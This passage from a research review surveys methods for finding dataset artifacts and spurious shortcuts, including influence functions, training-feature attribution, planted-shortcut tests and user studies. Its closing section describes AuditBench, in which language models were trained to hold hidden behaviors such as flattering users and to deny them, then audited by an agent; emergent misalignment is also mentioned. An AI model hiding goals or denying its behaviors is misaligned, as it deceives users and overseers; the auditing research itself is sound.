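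The first change also helped in a retraining test on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss to rank documents, and by 40% when it used the new one. The new loss seems promising for finding artifacts, because the model predicts examples that fit a shortcut confidently, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on facts.

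Simple keyword search is often hard to beat. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout Yu and colleagues' experiments. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, it found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other patterns. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that includes filtering training data for toxicity and bias, also concludes that no method is best on every task and simple baselines are sometimes good enough. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever type of method supports the claim they want to make.

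BM25 doesn't use the model, so when it matches an influence method, the influence scores may reflect little more than shared words. In that case, an influential training example that shares a word with the test input is weak evidence that the model depends on that word.

### Searching for patterns nobody suspects

A search of this kind would apply influence functions to many test inputs and look for features that recur among the top training examples. At ten minutes per input, Han and colleagues' setup would take about a week to process 1,000 inputs. The newer approximations are far more efficient, but the models are also bigger. Yu and colleagues' main comparison took about 2,400 GPU-hours. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing their experiments, including training the models, would take about 730 GPU-hours, and they scored samples of around 5 million sentences rather than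 all their text.

The search also needs inputs where the artifact affects the prediction. Koh and Liang started from a child the model had misclassified, but a researcher who doesn't yet suspect a particular artifact may have no such example. Someone must also read the top-ranked training examples and work out what they have in common. Scores for the words in those examples can help. A user study with planted shortcuts, described later, tested ranked training examples as one type of explanation.

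In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) estimate how training examples affect a concept instead of the loss on a single test input. A direction inside the model, such as that of a sparse autoencoder feature, represents the concept. They argue that individual test examples bias the results towards sentences with similar syntax. Their method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions on real fine-tuning data and on benchmarks for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more generally. A simpler approximation was more than ten times faster. Someone still has to choose the concept, although a search could in principle cover a whole dictionary of autoencoder features.

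*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example of tracing unexpected behavior to training data, though it doesn't use influence functions. The researchers start by describing a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, but don't have to name the feature that triggers it. To find triggers, their first tool, SURF, has a language model write prompts with various combinations of attributes, such as "is in Russian", and another model score how badly the responses fail. Attributes that occur in the worst cases are more likely to be used in the next round.

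Their second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the trigger. A language model first describes every training prompt and response with ten attributes each. Given a failure, TURF finds the 1,000 response attributes most similar to the unwanted behavior, then counts the prompt attributes that accompany them. Tulu 3, for example, sometimes answered with code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. Formal vocabulary accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches for code. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

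TURF ranks attributes by raw count, so an attribute that is common throughout the data could rank first without any special link to the behavior. TURF is closer to the word statistics discussed earlier than to influence functions, and like those statistics, it doesn't test what the model depends on.

Murray and colleagues therefore tested one case by retraining. About 250 training examples taught Tulu 3 to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" But the model also learned to reject true claims, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, made this mistake less often and still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Retraining without a group of examples takes a lot of compute, but it measures the group's joint effect, which individual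 influence scores do not.

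## Highlighting words inside influential training examples

Someone reading a ranked list of training examples has to guess what the examples share and which shared feature mattered. Twenty influential film reviews, for example, might have a genre, an actor and a rating out of ten in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduce this guesswork by scoring the words inside the retrieved examples, a method they call training-feature attribution.

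Highlighting words in influential training examples can also reveal a feature that the test input lacks. Suppose a model has learned to rely on ratings and misjudges a review that has none. There is no rating to highlight in that review, but the method might highlight ratings in the influential training reviews.

### From retrieved examples to words

The first step is to retrieve training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this by similarity, using the distance between the model's vectors for the two texts, and by relative influence, a variant of the influence function. Plain influence tends to favor mislabeled or unusual examples with a high loss, and the same few can rank near the top for many different test inputs. Relative influence divides the score by how far extra weight on the example would move the model's weights:

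s(z, z_test) = ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

With very strong damping, H⁻¹ becomes a constant times the identity matrix. The ranking is then the same as one by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which takes much less computation.

It is not clear which kind of retrieval is better. Pezeshkpour and Wallace (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, found that simple similarity retrieves different examples from gradient-based methods, but that both sets have similar desirable properties. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports better results for similarity than for influence functions, but similarity did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts.

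The second step is to score the words in the retrieved examples, and the third is to summarize the scores. One way to summarize them is a heatmap, which shows a few examples with their high-scoring words highlighted. Another is a list of how often each word gets a top score. A third is to train a small classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones, and then look at which words it relies on.

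The classifier has the advantage of ignoring words that are common everywhere. If "film" occurs in 80 of the 100 most influential reviews and 80 of the 100 least influential, it doesn't help to separate the two groups. A rating that occurs in 40 of the most influential and 2 of the least influential does help. But if the test review is about vampires, "vampire" may separate the groups just as well, because retrieval favors reviews on that subject.

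Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example in which the credit for a prediction divides exactly among the features of the training examples. Ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of features, with a penalty λ on large weights. Its prediction for a test input x* is a sum over training examples i and features k:

f(x*) = Σ_i Σ_k y_i x_ik (A x*)_k, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

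Here X is the table of training inputs. Suppose the correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example except one, which has x = (0, 2) and y = 2. If λ is 1 and the test input is (0, 3), then A x* is (0, 0.6). The sum has only one nonzero term, 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is the entire prediction. Training-data attribution would identify the right example, and training-feature attribution would also identify x₂ as the relevant feature within it.

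A neural network has no such exact division. Bacha and George instead calculate the gradient of the retrieval score with respect to the training input. This gradient estimates how a slight change to each part of the training example would strengthen or weaken the example's link to the test input. A plain gradient like this can miss a feature whose effect has already saturated.

### Ratings and word overlap

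Pezeshkpour and colleagues first looked for two artifacts that other researchers had already found. One was the numerical ratings in some IMDB reviews. They tested each method by measuring how often a rating appeared among its top five words.

| Method | Rating in the top five words |
|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0% |
| PMI | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Best hybrid | 99% |

The PMI figure is not comparable with the others because PMI uses only the training data, where most reviews have no rating. The other methods also used a test set of a hundred reviews, and the researchers had made sure that each one contained a rating. Integrated gradients therefore scored only texts with ratings, and the hybrid searched for training reviews related to such texts. Researchers who already knew to collect reviews with ratings would have little need for a method to discover that ratings matter.

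The comparison between integrated gradients and the hybrid is fairer because both used the same test reviews. However, the best of several hybrids achieved the 99% result, and someone looking for an unknown artifact would have to choose a hybrid without knowing which works best.

These percentages are hit rates for recovering a known feature, and they don't show that the feature is illegitimate. A rating is the reviewer's verdict, so a system for sorting reviews could reasonably use it, but a test of whether a model understands the prose should exclude it.

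On HANS, where the artifact is word overlap, influence alone found it 32.0% of the time and the best hybrid 80.9%, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. This is encouraging because overlap is hard to see in a list of words for a whole corpus, but a reader looking at a heatmap of a single pair can notice that the highlighted words occur in both sentences. As in Han and colleagues' experiments, though, the result may partly be due to resemblance, because retrieved pairs that resemble HANS pairs have more shared words to highlight.

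### New candidates in hate speech and BoolQ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a hate-speech dataset, their method flagged the words "white" and "trash". When they masked each word to check it, 33.3% of predictions changed for "white" and 5.0% for "trash", compared with 1.8% for random tokens. The model clearly depends on "white", while "trash" has a small effect.

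It is harder to say whether the words are legitimate, partly because of how the dataset was built. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. Crowdworkers then labeled 24,802 of these tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Only about 5% received the hate speech label.

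"White trash" is an insult aimed at poor white people. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech to include language meant to insult or humiliate members of a group, so the phrase as a whole is a legitimate feature. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) includes examples from the same data that fit this reading. Tweets with "white trash" are labeled hate speech, while one with "trash" alone is labeled "neither".

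This also complicates the masking test. Removing "white" from "white trash" removes the insult, and the correct label may change with it, so some of the 33.3% may be cases where the model responded sensibly.

The word "white" by itself is more suspicious. An ordinary tweet that mentions white people could enter the dataset only if it also contained a term from the list, so the link between "white" and hate speech is probably stronger in the dataset than on Twitter as a whole. Davidson and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the same data and found that the harmless tweets it wrongly flagged tended to mention race, sexuality or other social categories. Masking "white" only where "trash" doesn't follow would help separate the likely shortcut from the legitimate phrase "white trash".

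The other new candidate came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. The method pointed to the structure of the question, and paraphrasing questions did affect the model's predictions. A paraphrase should have the same answer as the original, so this is a weakness in the model.

However, question structure in BoolQ is not an artifact by Pezeshkpour and colleagues' own definition. The paraphrase test showed that the model depends on question structure, but it did not measure how that structure relates to the labels. A model can be sensitive to phrasing for reasons unrelated to how the questions were collected.

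### Nine graduate students

People may not recognize a word as an artifact even when it is near the top of a list. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted shortcuts in IMDB reviews and ran a user study to test whether the methods helped nine graduate students identify them. The students' accuracy was 3.7% with influence functions, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with the hybrid.

With influence functions, the students read whole reviews and almost never found the answer, which supports the complaint that began this section. The gap between integrated gradients and the hybrid is much less certain, because with nine people, a few different answers could have closed most of it. Even with the best method, the students were wrong more often than right.

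The shortcuts may also have been unusually easy to find. They were first names, pronouns or adjectives, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticizes this study and similar ones for covering only extreme cases. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) was a later and larger study in which 200 people assessed image classifiers, and its results were more discouraging.

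### The same idea for images

Bacha and George applied training-feature attribution to images, scoring each pixel. They ranked training images by the cosine between gradients, which tended to find images that looked related to the test image. They had also tried influence functions, but these often returned outliers. To reduce noise in the pixel scores, they averaged them over many copies of the training image with slight random changes.

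Their best demonstration is a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep, but not in the test images. The model learned to use the square, and often classified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified photos, and could not have highlighted the square because the photo didn't contain one. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their pixel scores were concentrated on the squares.

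In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied how common the shortcut was by adding a colored patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. They then tested the model on ships with the same patch. As the share of patched dogs rose, the model mistook more of the ships for dogs. A growing share of the highest-scoring pixels in the most harmful training images also fell inside the patch, so the method's output followed how much the model actually relied on it.

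They also tested the pixel scores on images without a planted patch. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the model on the result for one step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The top pixels did significantly better than random ones at every share from 10% to 60%.

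The scores are still only a rough guide. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.156, but keeping the top 20% lowered it by only about half as much. Using the whole image lowered it by 0.218. Part of the problem may be that an image with most of its pixels replaced no longer looks like anything the model has seen.

### Scoring tokens in language models

Scoring parts of a training text is easier for models that write text, because the loss on a document is an average over its tokens. The influence of the document therefore splits into one term per token:

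s_t = ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_t

Here g_t is the part of the document's gradient that comes from position t. A sentiment classifier has a single label for the whole review, so its loss doesn't divide this way.

These terms explain why Yu and colleagues got better results by scoring each document on its top ten tokens. Usually only a few tokens in a document contain the relevant evidence, and averaging over all the tokens hides it. The choice of loss also affects which tokens score highest. In one document stating an invented rule for sorting objects, the usual loss scored the objects' names highest. With the log-odds loss, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

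Deleting a token with a high score might not have changed what the model learned, because other tokens in the text may account for part of that score.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. The gradient of a whole response did not identify which responses had taught a behavior, but the gradient for the trigger token aligned with a relevant direction in all three training runs. This evidence covers a single token, whose gradient aligned with only one of the two reference directions tested.

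Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They train one copy of the model slightly towards a generated text and another slightly away from it, then measure how much the loss on each training text differs between the two. They can also split this difference by token to highlight words. For four generated sentences, removing the top-ranked training texts and retraining raised the loss more than removing those chosen by three other methods. But the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so a highly ranked text may have either supported or opposed the output.

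*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) retrieves the segments of training sentences that most affected the predicted label of one name, such as "Manchester United", rather than the labels of the whole sentence.

### Where the test examples come from

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say their method works when "a challenging validation set is available", which is its main limitation. The IMDB and HANS test sets were both designed to bring out the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise starting from an input that contains the suspected signal when ranking training examples, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't suspect anything yet.

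An ordinary validation set would make the search much harder. If 3% of reviews contain a rating, a random sample of 100 would include about three. Taking the top five words from each review gives 500 words, and only about three would be ratings even if the method flagged every one. A researcher could easily overlook them, especially since the model probably classifies those three reviews correctly.

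The researcher does not always need to know the artifact in advance, though. In the sheep experiment, noticing that the model often mistook sheep for cows would have been enough, because the search starts from a misclassified photo and the red square turns up in the training images. The search could also start from examples from another source or from errors that users report. But a model can also fail on such examples because they are difficult, mislabeled or unfamiliar, and the highlighted words will then have little to do with an artifact.

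## Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers plant shortcuts so that they can count how many a detection method misses, which they can't do on a real dataset. They insert a pattern that predicts the label into the training data, train a model on that data, confirm that the model uses the pattern, and then check whether the method finds it. They count a miss if the method doesn't find the pattern, and a false alarm if it reports the pattern for a model that doesn't use it.

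The confirmation step is easy to get wrong. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier test in which the background of a photo always revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. An attribution passed that test only if it highlighted the background. But a model trained on those photos could also recognize the animals without the background, so an attribution that highlighted the dog wasn't necessarily wrong.

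### Made-up tokens in real texts

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments. SST-2 sentences average 20 tokens, IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and 9% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic. The researchers invented tokens that don't occur in any of these texts and used them in three ways.

- *Single token:* one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
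- *Token in context:* these tokens give away the label only if a further token is also present.
- *Ordered pair:* both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

To make each example, they took a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, they also put one token of the pair into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't predict the label from that token alone.

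They trained a BERT model and a BiLSTM on each of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every one of these models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens are therefore the only useful clue in these texts, and the models trained with the shortcut use them. On ordinary test texts, these models were at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate on average than those trained on the original data, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

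Bastings and colleagues scored each attribution method in two ways. *Precision at k* is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut. They set k to 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find every token of the shortcut. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair 1st and the other 40th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

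The table gives precision as single token / token in context / ordered pair. It includes LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, mean of gradient | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
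| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
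| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| BiLSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| BiLSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

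For BERT, the gradient norm is close to perfect. Its mean rank is 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs on all three datasets, the lowest possible ranks. Using the gradient's mean instead of its norm more than halves the precision. For the BiLSTM, the gradient norm usually finds only one token of a pair. The second token of an ordered pair in IMDB ranks about 50th.

Integrated gradients does badly on BERT despite its theoretical advantages. With a zero baseline, its precision matches that of gradient times input to two decimals, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. A likely reason is that BERT first normalizes each token's embedding, which cancels out the embedding's length. The model's output is then nearly the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so averaging along the line adds nothing. That would also explain why switching from logits to probabilities makes no difference with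 this baseline. With the mask token as baseline, the same switch lowers precision on single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.70 to 0.28.

The mean ranks are worse than one would expect from the precision. With the mask baseline, a reader would have to check about 109 tokens of an IMDB review to find both parts of a token in context, and about 83 for an ordered pair.

A method that finds single-token shortcuts can still miss pairs. Gradient times input finds every single-token shortcut in the BiLSTM on IMDB, but its precision is 0.35 when the token needs a context. LIME's precision also depends on its settings. For single tokens in the toxicity data, its precision on BERT rises from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of each text to 0.98 with 1,000.

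According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the numbers for each token in the experiments described in the previous section. That configuration does very poorly here, and Bastings and colleagues think it explains why the standard attribution methods found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time in those experiments. Part of the advantage of training-feature attribution may therefore come from comparing it with weak versions of the other methods.

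Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The gap between the gradient norm and integrated gradients on BERT is far too large and consistent to be explained by variation between runs, but it may not hold for other models. Every scored text contained the shortcut and every model had learned it, so the experiment measures how often a method misses the shortcut, but not how often it would highlight the shortcut tokens in a model that ignores them.

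### Making the original content useless

Zhou and colleagues developed a way to guarantee that an accurate model uses the planted pattern. Before planting anything in a two-label dataset, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that relies only on the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the original content is useless. If the planted pattern matches the new labels and a model reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the pattern. They then measure how much of the total attribution falls within the region F that the pattern can change:

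share = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

This region has to include places where the pattern could have appeared but is absent. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, a model can recognize a negative image by its empty corner, and a method that highlights that corner is right. Zhou and colleagues point out that this highlight would have counted as an error in some earlier tests.

They applied this to photos of easily confused bird species, using blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks as planted patterns. Of 100 models, 70 reached 95% accuracy. For these models, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when features are added in different orders, performed best. It put 69% of its attribution inside a region that covered 40% of the image, compared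 with 40% for a random map.

The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. SHAP did better on large watermarks than on small ones, which is unfortunate because people are more likely to notice large ones without help. As the models became more accurate during training, and so more dependent on the pattern, most methods' scores for the region containing it rose only slightly or erratically.

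For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention learned this rule and reached over 97% accuracy. Over 11 training runs, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention, so someone reading the attention weights would hardly have noticed the rule. However, as in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, some of the attention on other words may reflect the articles next to them.

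They then tested for false alarms by making the articles in one half of each review reveal the label and choosing those in the other half at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention, and the random ones received about as much.

Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better on the original rule. With one exception, they found nearly as many of the articles as their limit on selected words allowed. In the second test, almost all the words they selected were articles, but they often included useless ones. These false alarms are hard to spot because a reader who sees "the" highlighted in both halves would reasonably conclude that both matter.

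Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and checking that the chosen method finds that feature, before analyzing a real model. This seems like good advice, especially because the best method for text depended so much on the model.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues studied the case where the person looking for a shortcut doesn't know what it is. They used hand X-rays labeled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labeled by severity of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes, or a slight background blur in one class of each dataset.

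To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal. A "normal" model had to switch its prediction less than 10% of the time for every signal and every class.

They then made three comparisons between attribution maps, using a standard measure of visual similarity. They described values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

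- *Known signal:* the map from a spurious model, on an image with the signal, against a map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- *Unknown signal:* the maps from a spurious and a normal model on an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert anyone.
- *False alarm:* the maps from a spurious and a normal model on an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as if it used the signal.

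For hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

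SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient. All four methods highlighted the tag at least moderately well, and results for stripes were similar, but none revealed the blur. Guided backpropagation had the best score for a known tag and the worst scores in the other two tag columns. Its maps seem to depend less on what the model has learned.

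False alarms were a severe problem for dog photos, where a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the models' maps with a map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.81 for normal models and 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag. With the plain gradient, the normal models' maps were closer to the tag-only map, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

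The unknown-signal figures, 0.35 to 0.39, are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, but these figures indicate only weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, two normal models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as "striped", for which the user supplies example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It gave no false alarms. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results didn't reveal that anything was wrong.

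For spurious models, influence functions placed more images containing the signal among the top-ranked training images, provided that the test image also contained it. But the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, a common check on such rankings, also rose for these models. Someone using this check might therefore trust a faulty model more than a sound one.

### What 200 people noticed

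In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or ranked training images. Half the participants, chosen at random, received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals.

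Without the warning, people gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without an explanation. With the warning, the median was 2 for TCAV, 3 for the other two explanations and 4 without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led warned people to reject it.

Some explanations may have had a small effect on the ratings of unwarned people. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one, while without an explanation it was 4 for both. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people had doubts at most. With ranked training images, the median was 3 for both models, which suggests that the images made people more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart.

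The results are more discouraging than those of the nine-student study described earlier, where participants were looking for a shortcut from the start. But they cover only image classifiers, and a quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning. A specialist who spent days with one model might do better.

### Traces that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations may contain useful information even if people overlook it. They also criticize the similarity measures. In a toy task, they compared an ideal heatmap, which always highlights the right region, with one of pure noise. The ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-signal measure, the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Because the two maps score so similarly, a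 moderate score is hard to interpret.

Their alternative replaces the human observer with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models on data with a planted artifact and 100 on clean data, and confirm which of them rely on it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models.

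The classifier's accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found nothing useful, and this shared baseline makes heatmaps, training examples and concepts directly comparable. In theory, a perfect classifier's loss would be 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The classifiers were usually not good enough to estimate the divergence from their loss, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead. On the toy task, the ideal heatmap scored 0.823 and the noise 0.512.

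They then tested real methods on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the artifact. On dSprites, integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and TracIn, the gradient-similarity method, scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On 3dshapes, integrated gradients reached at least 0.987 for all three artifacts, while TracIn scored between 0.68 and 0.87.

For integrated gradients on 3dshapes, the score was at least 0.984 even on artifact-free images from a class that never had the artifact in training. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use to recognize the model as spurious. Learning the artifact apparently changed how the models processed other images.

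The score measures whether the explanations differ in any detectable way, while the user study measured whether people notice and act on a difference, so both results can be true. The classifier also had an advantage over the participants, who didn't know about the artifact, because it was trained using 70 models that relied on that exact artifact. Someone with a single model and no particular artifact in mind has no such training set. They could make one by planting artifacts in other models, but this would help only if different artifacts left similar traces.

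### Weaker patterns and legitimate clues

Most planted shortcuts are much stronger than natural artifacts. In the datasets made by Bastings and colleagues, one in six training examples contained a shortcut that always predicted the correct label. Among the top PMI words in SNLI and MNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 8% of the examples with its label, and many significant words are only slightly more common with one label than with the others.

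*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* tests weaker patterns. It uses actors' names as shortcuts in movie reviews, one for each sentiment, and trains GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews (about 72), putting the "bad" actor in positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Putting the "good" actor in negative reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 70% to 33%. Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points, which suggests that a rare and unreliable artifact can still do some harm.

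To test detection, the researchers inserted either the shortcut name or a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores. The random names guard against crediting a method that highlights all names. LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution, separated the two groups better than integrated gradients. The new method finds the attention heads that push the model towards a label, then multiplies each word's attention weight by the evidence for that label the head would extract from the word. It takes one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from tests with names.

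The colored-patch experiment by Bacha and George also covers rarer patterns. But at each frequency they scored only five test images and the ten most harmful training images for each test image, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how common a pattern must be before the method finds it.

A harder problem is that tests with planted patterns have no legitimate clues that could outrank the pattern. In the texts used by Bastings and colleagues, the planted rule determined the label regardless of sentiment, so words like "terrible" didn't help predict it. In a real review, "terrible" is a good clue and will get a high score, so a shortcut that adds only a little evidence may rank well below it. A method that finds planted tokens with high precision may therefore not put artifacts at the top of its list for an ordinary dataset.

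Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing this by raising r above 0.5, which leaves some useful information in the original image. They used Shapley values, which SHAP is supposed to approximate, to calculate how much of the attribution the planted pattern should receive. For a perfect classifier, the pattern's share should be at least 1.5 − r. If r is 0.8, for example, at least 70% of the attribution should be inside the planted region. In many of the maps, the share was outside the permitted range. Even SHAP followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

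Planted shortcuts are also illegitimate by design, because a made-up token has no meaning and a hospital's tag contains no information about a child's bones. These tests can therefore measure whether a method finds what a model uses, but not how many of the method's candidates would be legitimate. The gradient norm's 0.99 is a hit rate for recovering a known shortcut from texts that contain it, so it doesn't measure what share of candidates on SST-2 itself would be legitimate.

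### Planted behaviors in language models

A chatbot has no fixed set of labels, so newer benchmarks plant behaviors instead of links between words and labels. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

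The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but made little difference for models that had learned from sample conversations.

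None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench uses the training data, influence functions or attribution scores for input words, so the figures don't apply directly to those methods. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent then ignored, failed to distinguish from noise or didn't turn into a hypothesis. That finding probably does carry over, and the same thing may have happened to the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

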